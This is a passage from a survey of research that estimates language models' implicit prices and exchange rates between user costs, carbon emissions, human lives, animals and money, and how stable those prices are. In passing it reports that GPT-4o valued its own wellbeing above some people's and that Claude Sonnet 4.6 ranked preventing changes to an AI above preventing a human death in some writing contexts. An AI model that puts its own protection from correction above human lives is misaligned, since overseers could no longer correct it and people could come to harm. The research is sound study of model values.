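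A model's implicit prices also matter when the user makes the final decision. An assistant could list flights accurately and still influence carbon emissions through the sentence it writes next to each one. Maksimenko, Xin and colleagues (2025) used this kind of influence deliberately in *Large Language Models Enable Personalized Nudges to Promote Carbon Offsetting*. They had models imitate air travellers to design messages that would persuade real travellers to pay for carbon offsets.

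### Waiting time against emissions

Neither of the two main experiments measures how long a model would make its user wait to avoid a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The flight list has no journey times, and the animal bookings involve no delay. The waiting-room studies and the toll-road study by Yan and colleagues cover only effects on the user. So does the work on time, risk, walking distance and hotel features mentioned in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), an overview of research on models as consumers.

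Arunasalam and colleagues came closest to measuring this trade-off when they asked six models and a group of people how to travel from New York to Boston. All six models recommended the train in every run. Of the people, 60% recommended the train, 21% flying, 15% driving and 4% the bus. The train is probably cleaner than flying, but it also runs between the two city centres, so a model that considered only the user's convenience could well recommend it. The prompt included no fares, journey times or emissions, and the answers don't show how much extra travel time a model would recommend to save a kilogram of emissions.

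Dividing a carbon price by a price of time doesn't fill the gap, because the models' prices for waiting differ so much. At 100 euros a tonne, cutting emissions by 40 kg would justify a delay of about 22 minutes at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price for waiting and 20 hours at Gemini 2.0 Flash's. It would be unreasonable for a travel assistant to add 20 hours to a journey for that saving.

Prices for time spent in a waiting room can't be applied to delivery delays, because someone waiting for a parcel can work, sleep or go out, and many people wouldn't mind getting it a day later. Suppose a slower delivery saves 1 kg of emissions, worth 20 cents at $200 a tonne. If each hour of delay were valued at $5, as an hour of the user's time might be, the saving would justify a delay of less than two and a half minutes, and an assistant should always choose the faster delivery.

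A simple, direct test would offer the model a train and a plane at the same fare, with the train saving 80 kg of emissions, and lengthen the train journey in steps from 15 minutes longer than the flight to eight hours longer. If the model switched to the plane when the train took two hours longer, its exchange rate would be 40 kg an hour. For parcels, the delays should range from an hour to perhaps two weeks, and the prompt should state whether anyone has to be at home. Researchers already vary prices, ratings and persuasive messages on the shopping site in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, and could vary delivery dates and emissions too.

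## Exchange rates from comparisons of outcomes: lives, animals and money

Researchers can estimate a model's exchange rate between two harms by asking it to compare outcomes directly, without a fare or a user in the prompt. For example, they can ask whether it prefers saving ten people in one country or one person in another, and infer from many such answers how many lives in the first country it trades for one in the second. The best-known rates come from Mazeika and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

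These rates cover only harm to third parties. Nobody in the questions has asked the model for anything, and no user loses time or money whichever option the model picks.

### The outcomes and the models

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of things that might happen and had 23 models, 18 open-source and five proprietary, compare them in pairs. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The descriptions range from the model receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Money appears as sums that "you" receive, from $10 to $500,000 in the published examples.

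Few of those twenty examples concern the environment. One is a national carbon tax in the United States, and another is the discovery of a new species in the Amazon. The paper gives no exchange rate for either, and neither could yield a price as written, because neither includes a quantity that a researcher could vary. A model could rank the carbon tax above the kayak and still give up nothing to avoid a tonne of emissions.

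The researchers usually put each question to a model ten times at temperature 1. Doing this for every pair, in both orders, would take about 2.5 million answers per model, so they started with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted the Thurstonian model to the answers. They then added pairs of outcomes that had similar fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons so far, refitting after each batch. For the same number of questions, this gave more accurate utilities than choosing pairs at random.

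Fitting utilities to a language model's choices assumes that inconsistent answers are noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports tests that reject this assumption for every model and dataset examined. The utilities therefore summarize the choices but may not describe how the model makes them.

### From utilities to an exchange rate

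To get exchange rates, the researchers used outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be people from one country, and estimated a utility for each quantity. They then fitted a curve for each X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

b_X is the utility of a single unit, since ln 1 = 0, and a_X sets how much each doubling of the quantity adds to the utility. Goods whose curves fitted badly (a mean squared error above 0.05) were left out.

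Quantities of two goods are equally valued where their curves have the same height. Setting a_X ln N_X + b_X equal to a_Y ln N_Y + b_Y and solving gives

N_X = exp((b_Y − b_X) / a_X) × N_Y^(a_Y / a_X)

When both goods have the same slope a, the power is 1 and the exchange rate is exp((b_Y − b_X) / a) at every quantity. For example, if a = 1 and b_Y exceeds b_X by 2.3, about ten units of X are worth one unit of Y.

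When the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on how many are saved. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fit gives a = 1 and b = 2 for people saved, and a = 0.5 and b = 0 for goats saved. Saving P people then has the same utility as saving exp(4) × P², or about 55 × P², goats.

| People saved | Goats valued equally | Goats per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 55 |
| 10 | 5,460 | 546 |
| 100 | 546,000 | 5,460 |

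The same answers therefore support both "a person is worth 55 goats" and "a person is worth 5,460 goats". The rate also depends on which good the comparison starts from. One goat has the same utility as 0.135 of a person, or only 7.4 goats per person.

Mazeika and colleagues combine the comparisons in both directions so that they can express every good in units of one reference good. One way to do this would be to take the geometric mean of 55 and 7.4, which is about 20. With these curves, 20 goats per person is the correct rate only when the number of people saved is a little over one third. A published rate is therefore much easier to interpret if the two slopes, or at least the quantities, appear next to it.

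### The rates reported for GPT-4o

All the numerical rates in the paper are for GPT-4o. Besides trading ten American lives for one Japanese life, the model traded about ten Christian lives for one atheist's life. It ranked Chinese lives above American ones and below Pakistani ones. Pirate Wires, an online publication, gives a rate of roughly 20 American lives for one Nigerian life. Combined with the Japanese figure, that would make one Nigerian life worth about two Japanese lives.

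Another experiment compared the wellbeing of particular people and AI systems, measured in quality-adjusted life years (one is a year in full health). Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people, which they call selfish. An independent test on the smaller GPT-4o-mini casts doubt on that reading. The model assigned much higher utility to years given to "you" than to the same years when a note said "you" meant an AI assistant, so it may not have taken the plain "you" to mean an AI.

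The paper mentions animal species among the goods one could compare and a goat as a possible reference good, but reports no exchange rates for animals.

### Equal lives and forced choices

The main objection to the published rates is that the forced choice may produce a difference where the model has none. The only permitted answers are "A" and "B", and neither can show that the model values two lives equally.

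Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested GPT-4o's preferences among the 11 countries from the original exchange-rate analysis. They had the model rate its preference within every pair of countries, in both orders and three times over. They used a four-point scale, on which every point favoured one country or the other, and a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. On the four-point scale, some countries scored clearly higher than others. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" every time, so all 11 countries got the same score.

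Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of fitting utilities and logarithmic curves, so they did not recalculate the ten-to-one rate. They reproduced the unequal ranking, but it disappeared when they added one answer to the list.

An appendix to *Utility Engineering* describes how models choose between options they value about equally. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. With $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it took the car. GPT-4o therefore seems to answer "A" when the options are about equally good, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually answered "B" in such cases. Averaging over both orders counts these answers as an even split. For a wide range of models, it also made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices that were not used to fit them.

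This answers part of the objection, because position bias alone would average out to a rate of one to one, not ten to one. But a model without a preference could also have a habit unrelated to position, such as picking the poorer country, and swapping the order wouldn't remove that. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar habit. Models received a list of preferences and questions that the list didn't settle. When the researchers removed the option "uncertain", almost all the answers went to "yes" rather than dividing evenly between "yes" and "no". Those questions were about preferences stated in the prompt, not the models' own values, but the results show that removing a neutral answer can push nearly all the undecided cases to one side.

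#### How a tie-break can look like a rate

A preference that only breaks ties can produce a large exchange rate. For example, a model might always save the larger number of people and favour Japanese people over Americans only when the numbers are equal. If researchers asked it to choose between saving groups of 1, 10 or 100 people from either country, its choices would give this ranking, from worst to best: 1 American, 1 Japanese, 10 Americans, 10 Japanese, 100 Americans, 100 Japanese.

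If the fit spaces these six outcomes evenly, multiplying the number of lives by ten adds two steps and changing the nationality from American to Japanese adds one. The curves then imply that one Japanese life is worth 10^(1/2), or about 3.2, American lives, although the model would always save two Americans over one Japanese person. If the model ranked 11 countries whenever the numbers of lives were equal, the implied rate between the top and bottom countries would be 10^(10/11), or about 8.

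These numbers are hypothetical, and more closely spaced quantities would shrink the effect, so it may not explain GPT-4o's rates. Researchers could rule it out by asking the model directly to compare two Americans with one Japanese person, then three with one, and so on, without relying on a fitted curve. This check is more important because the sampling method concentrates on pairs with similar utilities, where a tie-break would decide the answer.

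#### What a neutral answer means

An answer of "no preference" is also ambiguous. Companies train their models to avoid ranking nationalities, and Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny preferring some nationalities over others when asked directly. On their view, the neutral answers that Khan and colleagues collected could be denials of a preference that forced choices reveal.

Unequal numbers would also help here. A model that counts all lives equally should answer "no preference" between one American and one Japanese person, but choose to save ten Americans over one Japanese person. If it still answers "no preference" at ten to one, it is probably declining to compare nationalities, and its neutral answers are weak evidence of how it values lives.

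A chooser can also be torn between two options without finding them equally good. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that a forced choice hides both indifference and conflict. *Mind the Gap* (2026) distinguishes the two by adding two answer options to a set of moral dilemmas, "Equal" for actions that are equally valid and "Depends" for cases the model can't decide.

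Researchers then have to decide how to count neutral answers. *Mind the Gap* excludes them from its rankings and reports their frequency separately, which is essential for interpreting the rankings. If a model answers "Equal" 98 times out of 100 and picks the Japanese person twice, excluding the neutral answers leaves a unanimous preference for the Japanese person. Counting each neutral answer as half a vote for each side gives the Japanese person 51% of the vote.

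### Reruns on newer models

In late 2025 a pseudonymous writer, Arctotherium, used a similar method on newer models, in an article that Pirate Wires republished. The outcomes were again people saved from terminal illness. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices implied that one black life was worth about eight white lives, and one South Asian life about eighteen. GPT-5's choices implied almost equal values for all the nonwhite groups, but about a twentieth as much for white lives. Grok 4 Fast was the only model tested that came close to equality for both race and sex. Large differences therefore appear in models other than GPT-4o, but the same objection applies because these choices were also forced.

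One result suggests that the rates depend heavily on names. In a comparison of immigration categories, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom, although people mostly use the two terms for the same group. The tone of the label seems to have affected the ranking. Researchers comparing environmental harms this way should try several names for each one, because "toxic waste" and "industrial by-products" could get very different rates even when they refer to the same material.

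*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) includes a few animals in its comparisons. For a DeepSeek model, the outcomes with the highest fitted utilities in the animal category were saving 60 humans, 60 giraffes and one human, in that order. Read literally, this ranking values one human life at less than 60 giraffes, but puts humans above giraffes at equal numbers. This gives only a bound on the exchange rate, as a single flight booking does for a carbon price. The ranking also depends on how the model interpreted the question, since 60 giraffes might rank higher as part of an endangered population.

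In that paper, the DeepSeek model ranked saving 1,000 Christians as its highest outcome, ahead of saving 1,000 atheists, whereas GPT-4o had valued Christian lives at about a tenth of atheist ones. The DeepSeek model's highest-ranked policy was a $2 trillion Green New Deal, a ten-year programme to move to renewable energy. Unlike the carbon tax, this policy has a cost, but the paper offered only one amount, so its results don't show how much more the model would have accepted.

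*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), another rerun, tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 50 outcomes. It let each model reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing, and found that exchange rates shifted between deployment contexts by a median factor of 2.47. Reasoning may itself have a large effect, since Mazeika has said that letting models reason first brings the original exchange rates much closer to one. If that holds in general, the most striking figures describe quick single-letter answers and would be a poor guide to an assistant that reasons before it acts.

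### A question with no user in it

The original prompt presents two observations about the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer, without describing a decision. If one option is that 500 people in one country survive a terminal illness and the other is that 600 people in another country do, the prompt doesn't specify what happens to the group the model doesn't pick. The model may be treating the options as news, which also carries information about the rest of the world. For example, news that 500 people recovered from a disease implies that 500 people had it.

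An independent rerun used the paper's code but changed each option to also state who would die. GPT-4o's rate then fell from about 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life to about 1.7, and from about 5.9 Christian lives for one atheist life to about 1.4. Mazeika replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, so the utilities needn't be the same. That is a fair defence of the fit, but it weakens the claim that the original rates measured the value of a life. The new wording is closer to the choice an assistant makes when it books a flight, because booking causes one outcome and prevents the other.

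These comparisons offer the money to the model itself, as in "You receive $500,000", but a model has no ordinary use for money. A rate between lives and dollars would therefore tell us little about how much of a user's money an assistant should or would spend.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an environmental exchange rate for a model that can either keep tokens (a kind of play money) or deliver environmental units. The rate is the number of kept tokens that one delivered unit is worth to the model. This is closer to a price than a rate based on choices between groups of strangers, because the model has to give something up to help the environment. But the tokens belong to the model, and a researcher would need to give them to a user to measure an assistant's price for an external cost.

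The last difference is quantity, which may be the most troublesome one for carbon. The published comparisons involve whole lives, often dozens or hundreds of them, while the flight to Los Angeles involves 40 kg of carbon dioxide. Extending a logarithmic curve to that scale gives absurd results because the curve treats every halving as equally valuable. An assistant that followed it would pay as much to cut a flight's emissions from 80 kg to 40 kg as to cut a country's from 80 million tonnes to 40 million. It would also put an infinite value on eliminating the last gram, since ln N has no lower limit as N approaches zero. These problems arise even if the curve fits well between one life and a thousand, so researchers who want to price the harm from a delivery need to ask about the amounts a delivery involves.

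## Whether the prices are coherent and stable

An implied price helps predict an assistant's next choice only if it is coherent, meaning it fits the assistant's other choices, and stable, meaning it stays about the same when the question is reworded. A model's prices can have one property without the other. For example, if a model pays up to $100 to avoid a tonne of emissions when asked in English and up to $1,000 when asked in Dutch, its price is unstable across languages, but its choices may be perfectly coherent within each one.

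### Choices that go round in a circle

Preferences are transitive if a model that chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. Sensible rules can violate transitivity. Suppose an assistant choosing between two flights ignores fare differences of up to $25 and takes the cleaner one, but takes the cheaper one when the difference is larger. Three flights cost $400, $420 and $440 and emit 450, 430 and 420 kg, respectively. The assistant takes the $420 flight over the $400 one and the $440 flight over the $420 one, but the $400 flight over the $440 one.

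No price per tonne fits all three choices. Paying $20 to save the last 10 kg implies a price of at least $2,000 a tonne, while refusing to pay $40 to save 30 kg implies a price of at most $1,333.

Mazeika and colleagues drew random triples from their 500 outcomes and measured how often a model's choices were circular, meaning that it preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. The rate fell as models scored higher on a test of general knowledge, and it was below 1% for the largest models. Random answers would be circular a quarter of the time, because three pairs allow eight patterns of answers and two of those are circular.

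This is good evidence that the larger models rank outcomes consistently, but weaker evidence that they have a consistent price. Many random triples contain outcomes of very different value, such as a kayak and an asteroid strike, while circular preferences arise mostly among outcomes of similar value. Each outcome is also a short description of a single event, so the test is unlikely to reveal a rule that weighs two attributes differently depending on the gap between them. An assistant can also be perfectly transitive while giving emissions no weight, for example by always booking the cheapest flight.

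Many external costs are risks, so how a model treats uncertain outcomes also matters. Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility a model assigned to a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, with the average utility of its possible results. The gap between the two shrank as models became more capable, both when the prompt gave the probabilities and when the model had to judge them itself, as with the result of an election.

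Choices over time were less coherent. The same researchers offered models $1,000 now or another sum after one to 60 months, and GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, which divides a sum by 1 + kn after a delay of n months. People tend to discount the future this way too, but it makes choices depend on when someone asks. With an invented k of 0.02, a model would prefer $1,200 in five years, worth about $545 today, to $1,000 in four years, worth about $510. After four years, it would take the $1,000 instead, because $1,200 a year away would then be worth only about $968.

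Carbon dioxide does damage over a very long time, so a carbon price based on such a curve could depend on when the question is asked. But the experiment covers only money and delays of up to five years, and a model might discount harm to other people differently.

### Turning down a better offer

A coherent model should always take free money, such as a reward for waiting zero minutes. Cedro and colleagues found that each of their six models rejected or undervalued a free reward in at least one of the four scenarios. People also do this, often because they suspect a hidden drawback.

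The refusals of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000 euros are also incoherent, since the models accepted smaller sums. These refusals were most noticeable for DeepSeek V3 in the waiting scenario and for Llama 3.3 70B in the food delivery scenario. The prompt may be part of the cause. It gives every reward in euros and cents, so a round sum appears as "10 euros and 0 cents", which looks slightly odd next to the other offers.

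Letting the models reason before they answered greatly reduced both problems. The refusals of free money disappeared for DeepSeek and GPT-4o and became rarer for Llama, Mixtral 8x22B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the switch from refusing to accepting became less sharp for all six models. Similarly, when Kireyev let five models reason before booking a hotel, the hotels' features explained the choices of four of them less well than without reasoning. Reasoning seems to remove some strange refusals but increase variation between runs.

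### More harm at the same price

A larger harm should cost more. In the electric shock scenario, Llama and DeepSeek accepted about one euro for any shock below roughly two thirds of the user's pain tolerance. A shock at 10% of tolerance therefore had about the same price as one at 60%, which would hurt far more.

The test can be stricter for carbon dioxide than for pain. The price of pain need not double exactly when the pain doubles, but one passenger's emissions are so small that the 400th kilogram does as much damage as the first. The acceptable surcharge should therefore be proportional to the emissions avoided.

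A change of unit should make no difference. Kunkel and colleagues remark that answers about ecosystems depend on whether the question uses billions or trillions, but they give no figures. A researcher could easily test for unit effects with carbon by asking for a price per kilogram in one prompt and a price per tonne in another. A model that answers 20 cents per kilogram should answer $200 per tonne.

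### Dividing a budget with someone else

Economists also test coherence by asking people to divide a budget between two goods at different prices. Suppose a user gives an assistant $100 to divide between the user's comfort and cleaning up a local river.

| | Price of a unit of comfort | Price of a unit of clean-up | The assistant buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | $1 | $2 | 10 of comfort, 45 of clean-up |
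| Second round | $2 | $1 | 45 of comfort, 10 of clean-up |

In each round, the assistant could have bought the other combination for $65 and had $35 left. Its choice in the first round therefore implies that it prefers the combination with more clean-up, and its choice in the second implies the opposite. No fixed set of preferences explains both choices if the assistant always prefers more of each good.

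According to Cedro and colleagues, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen et al., 2023) found that ChatGPT's budget decisions were more coherent than people's in the areas of risk, time, food and social preferences. Social preferences are the relevant area here because they concern what other people receive. Mazeika and colleagues object that such studies cover only a handful of narrowly defined choices.

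Even a perfect result would reveal little about how much weight a model puts on others, because an assistant that spends the whole $100 on its user in every round is entirely coherent. A model might also treat someone receiving a gift differently from someone suffering the side effects of another person's purchase.

### Multiplying two exchange rates

If an assistant has a price for waiting and a price for emissions, the two together imply how long it should make its user wait to save a kilogram:

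minutes per kilogram = (minutes per euro) × (euros per kilogram)

Suppose an assistant values an hour of the user's time at €5 and a kilogram of emissions at €0.20. At that rate, €0.20 is worth 2.4 minutes, so the assistant should accept a delay of up to about 2.4 minutes for each kilogram avoided. A researcher can test this by offering slower but cleaner deliveries at the same price and seeing where the assistant switches.

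If it switches at 10 minutes instead, someone could take money from the user without changing anything else. The assistant accepts a 10-minute delay to save a kilogram, then takes 20 cents to emit the kilogram after all, then pays 83 cents to get the 10 minutes back. The delivery time and the emissions are the same as at the start, and the user has lost 63 cents. (This assumes that the assistant buys and sells at the same prices. If its willingness to accept is higher than its willingness to pay, it would refuse some of these trades.)

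The studies of flights, animal bookings, carbon prices and lives didn't run this test on an external cost. Their published numbers aren't enough to run it either, because they don't include a direct exchange rate between the user's time and the harm.

A single fitted model can't provide the test either. In the logit model,

(β_C / β_T) × (β_E / β_C) = β_E / β_T

and the cost weight always cancels. The invented furniture delivery gave 30 minutes per dollar and $0.20 per kilogram, which multiply to 6 minutes per kilogram, and dividing the emissions weight by the waiting weight gave 6 minutes too. The two had to agree, however incoherent the choices behind them were. Exchange rates read from one set of Thurstonian utilities have the same weakness. A real test needs three separate sets of questions, each varying only two of the three attributes, and three separate fits.

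### What happens when the prompt changes

The next table shows how far prices moved in two studies that changed one thing at a time. Each figure is the new price divided by the original, so 2 means the price doubled. Each pair of figures gives the lowest and then the highest multiple among the models. The prices cover only effects on the user, namely an hour in a waiting room in the first study and a point of hotel review score in the second.

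| Change to the prompt | Study | New price as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|---|
| French instead of English | Cedro and colleagues | 1.4 to 11 |
| Dutch instead of English | Cedro and colleagues | 1.4 to more than 125 |
| Chinese instead of English | Cedro and colleagues | 0.5 to more than 1,000 |
| The user asks in the first person | Cedro and colleagues | 0.4 to 6 |
| The appointment is with a doctor, lawyer or hairdresser | Cedro and colleagues | 0.3 to 4 |
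| Reasoning before the answer | Cedro and colleagues | 0.07 to 0.96 |
| Hotel details as structured data | Kireyev | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| Price at the top of the hotel's details | Kireyev | 0.8 to 1.4 |
| Booking for a "value-conscious" client | Kireyev | 1.04 to 3.1 |
| Reasoning before the answer | Kireyev | 0.14 to 0.83 |

Two results are missing from these ranges. With reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash's price for waiting fell below the lowest sum on offer. With structured data, the small model Phi-4 Mini's choices no longer depended on the hotel's price, so they implied no price for a review point.

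#### Language

Changing the prompt's language had by far the largest effect. Across the English versions, Llama's price for an hour's wait was the most stable of the six models, staying between 92 and 96 cents even when the appointment or the user's gender changed. But in Chinese, Llama refused every offer up to €1,000.

Cedro and colleagues doubt that the models were inferring a higher cost of living from the language, since the pattern doesn't match living costs. Some models may instead answer "no" more often in certain languages. In a yes-or-no test, that tendency raises the price and can push it beyond the top of the scale. Trhlik and colleagues report that the utilities of Mazeika and colleagues stayed coherent in seven other languages, perhaps because a choice between two outcomes doesn't have this problem.

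#### Who is asking, and for what

The price can reasonably change with the type of appointment, since postponing a visit to the doctor could matter more than postponing a haircut. But the models' prices didn't change in the same direction. Mixtral required €32 to delay a doctor's appointment and €2.10 to delay a lawyer's, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet required €7.95 for the doctor and €12.60 for the lawyer.

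A price that changes between third-person and first-person prompts is harder to defend. GPT-4o's price fell from €5.32 when the prompt described "the user" to €2.49 when the user wrote "I", while Gemini's rose from €0.20 to €1.19. Most people write to an assistant in the first person, so the original prices, which come from third-person prompts, may not apply in ordinary use.

Describing the client as "value-conscious" made all six models willing to pay more for a review point, although one would expect them to care more about price. Gemma2 9B's figure rose from $70 to $215. Perhaps the models took "value" to mean quality for money rather than a low bill. A company that added this description to save its customers money might lead them to spend more.

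Kireyev resampled his hotel pairs and got a 95% interval of $59 to $78 for Gemma2 9B's price in the main study. The model's prices of $215 for the value-conscious client and $37 after reasoning both fall far outside that interval.

Much less is known about how the user's identity affects the prices models put on external costs. Kunkel and colleagues gave three models professional roles, such as finance chief or campaigner, or had the user claim the same roles, but they measured environmental attitudes rather than the price of carbon. When the user claimed a role, the models' scores for feelings and opinions, on scales from 0 to 10, moved by an average of 0.74 points for GPT-5.2, 1.63 for Grok 4.1 and 1.93 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A shift of almost two points is large, because nearly all the models in the study scored between 6 and 10.

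It is unclear whether a finance chief also gets a lower carbon price than a campaigner. In the same study, the stated prices were only weakly related to the attitudes, so the prices might move much less than the attitudes, or much more. Repeating the carbon question with each role would be an easy way to find out.

#### Reasoning

In both studies in the table, reasoning lowered every price that the researchers could measure. The models accepted less money for the user's time and paid less for a better-reviewed room, so they seem to have given money more weight after reasoning. For Phi-4 Mini, the price of a review point fell from $1,020 to $147. Prices also became more alike across the five models that reasoned, with the highest falling from about 15 times the lowest to less than 8 times.

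In the water-quality survey, reasoning had the opposite effect, more than doubling the highest tax that two models gave as worth paying. The models had to name a sum rather than make a choice, and the benefit was partly public, so either difference might explain the reversal. Until someone tests reasoning on a choice between fares and emissions, it isn't safe to assume that it would raise or lower a carbon price.

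#### The order and number of options

The flight study comes closest to testing whether a choice that involves an external cost is stable. In April 2025, Arunasalam and colleagues reordered the options in three ways and rephrased the prompt in three ways, using two tasks for each kind of change. Rephrasing the prompt mostly made no difference, though it occasionally changed the choices of GPT-3.5 and the two Llama models. Reordering the options substantially changed the choices of all six models. The researchers describe their three multiple-choice tasks, including the flight task, as highly brittle to the order of the options.

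Four flights can be listed in 24 orders. A test of carbon prices doesn't have to use every order, but it should list each flight equally often in each position.

Adding options was less disruptive in the hotel study. Ranking the models by the weight they put on price gave nearly the same order with three hotels as with two (a rank correlation of about 0.9). For five models that also saw lists of five hotels, the weights from the two-hotel choices predicted the chosen hotel 42% to 52% of the time, against 20% by chance. However, Mistral-Nemo 12B, which had only just passed the screen for position bias, booked the first of the five hotels in 55.5% of cases.

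### The same question inside five tasks

Assistants usually make choices as part of a larger task. Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the task changes exchange rates. They gave five models the same pairs of outcomes in five deployment contexts. In four of them, the model had to choose an option while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video diary script. A line before the options named the task, and a line after them told the model to reason with that task in mind. The fifth, neutral context contained only the question.

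The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 50 outcomes included a death averted in each of seven world regions, 100 elephants or bees saved, sums of money from $1 to $100 million gained or owed, and events such as nuclear war. Some outcomes gave AI systems more power or protected them from changes. Each model compared every pair of outcomes 20 times in every context, ten times in each order, giving 122,500 votes per model. The people and animals are third parties, but no user buys anything in these comparisons.

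The researchers fitted a separate set of Thurstonian utilities in each context, always giving the outcome "no change" a utility of zero. Fixing zero makes the ratio of two utilities meaningful, because the arbitrary unit cancels. For each pair of outcomes, they calculated this ratio in all five contexts and divided the largest by the smallest. The median across pairs was 2.47, averaged over the models. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest median, at 1.69, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest, at 3.68.

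The 2.47 figure compares the two most extreme of five contexts, so adding more contexts could raise it but not lower it. Any two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55. For a tenth of the pairs, the largest ratio was more than about 22 times the smallest, but this probably comes more from the arithmetic than from the models. Gaining one dollar is hardly different from "no change", so its utility is close to zero and any ratio to it is unreliable.

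Some of the variation must also be random. Each outcome appeared in 980 votes per context, so random error is probably small for a typical pair. Running one context twice and comparing the results would measure this error.

A companion experiment includes such a comparison. The same models chose between 15 countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the surrounding task significantly altered the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons. Paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature in 8 of 150, about what chance would produce. The surrounding task therefore mattered much more than wording or sampling, at least for this model's opinions about countries.

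The Reddit post produced the most unusual rankings of outcomes, and the neutral prompt came second. Most other studies use something like the neutral prompt, so their results come from a context that is not particularly typical.

Some changes in ranking would be alarming in an assistant with real responsibilities. In the school essay, for six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

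There are two reasons not to apply the factor of 2.47 directly to an assistant that books flights. All four added contexts are writing tasks, and booking a flight could shift the results from the neutral prompt by more or less than they did. The model may also have been judging what a teacher or a Reddit audience would want to read, without changing its own weighting. Trhlik and colleagues leave that question open. But a booking assistant also has to guess what its user wants, so its choices wouldn't be more stable even if that explanation were right.

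### Does the money value of a life nearly double?

The researchers also looked at ratios with money in the denominator. When they compared human life with gaining $1 million, the largest ratio was 1.84 times the smallest. With $100 million, the largest was 1.93 times the smallest. They conclude that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double depending on the context.

That conclusion holds only if utility is proportional to money. The dollar value of a life is the amount m whose utility, u(m), equals the utility of saving the life. If u(m) = c × m, the ratio of two utilities equals the ratio of their dollar values, so a life with 1.84 times the utility of $1 million is worth $1.84 million.

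Utility is very unlikely to be linear in money over this range, because $100 million would then be exactly 100 times as good as $1 million. Suppose a model prefers $100 million to no change 98% of the time, which corresponds to a utility of about 3 if every outcome has a standard deviation of 1. The utility of $1 million would then be 0.03, and the model would prefer $1 million to no change only about 51% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues instead use a logarithmic curve to calculate their exchange rates.

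The next table shows what a 1.84-fold rise in the utility of saving a life would mean in dollars for three possible curves. The logarithmic row uses invented numbers, in which each tenfold increase in money adds 0.25 to utility, $10,000 has a utility of 1, and $100 million has a utility of 2. The utility of saving a life rises from 1 to 1.84.

| Utility of money | Rise in the dollar value of a life |
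|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.84 times |
| Square root | 3.4 times |
| Logarithm | about 2,300 times, from $10,000 to $23 million |

More generally, if each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before and the curve has the same shape in both contexts, the dollar value must rise by more than the utility ratio. "Nearly doubles" would then be the minimum increase between the two most extreme contexts. The real factor could be far higher, though the 2,300 is only an illustration.

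The curve for money may change between contexts. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave debts much more weight in the Reddit post than elsewhere. A better method would be to find, for each context, the sum of money with the same utility as saving a life. The published utilities allow only a rough estimate of this, because each sum they include is at least 100 times the one before it.

### Stable rankings, unstable amounts

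The best evidence for stability is that models ranked the 50 outcomes similarly in different contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. The correlation is this high largely because many comparisons are easy, such as ranking nuclear war below receiving $100, which a model will do in almost any context. Among outcomes that involve human life, the average correlation was 0.88, and for Qwen3 it fell to 0.42 between the two least similar contexts. After correction for multiple testing, 61% of all outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

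Rankings and amounts can even lead to opposite conclusions. The table compares changes in ranking with changes in amount for five types of outcome. As before, each ratio is the largest value divided by the smallest across the five contexts.

| Type of outcome | Average change in rank | Change in ratio to $1 million | Change in ratio to $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 3.1 places | 1.58 | 1.87 |
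| Human life | 2.9 places | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| Protection of the AI itself | 2.7 places | 2.17 | 2.36 |
| Power for AI systems | 2.7 places | 2.31 | 2.24 |
| World events | 1.4 places | 2.73 | 2.45 |

The ranks of world events changed least, but their ratios to money changed most. The reverse was true of animal outcomes. This is probably because the animal outcomes have similar utilities, so a small change is enough to swap their ranks, while the utility of nuclear war can change a lot and still leave it at or near the bottom. Nuclear war's utility is also hard to measure, because an outcome that loses nearly every comparison could be slightly worse than the rest or immensely worse.

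The order of the models is also fairly stable. In the hotel study, the ranking of models by their price for a review point had a correlation with the original ranking of at least 0.89 under three of the four changes and 0.70 under the fourth, reasoning. Ranking the six models in the waiting-room study by their reported prices gives correlations with the original order of about 0.9 for Dutch and French, 0.8 for the first person, 0.7 for reasoning and 0.5 for Chinese. These figures are rough because there are only five or six models, but they support a claim such as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet puts a higher price on waiting than Gemini 2.0 Flash", which held in every version of the prompt.

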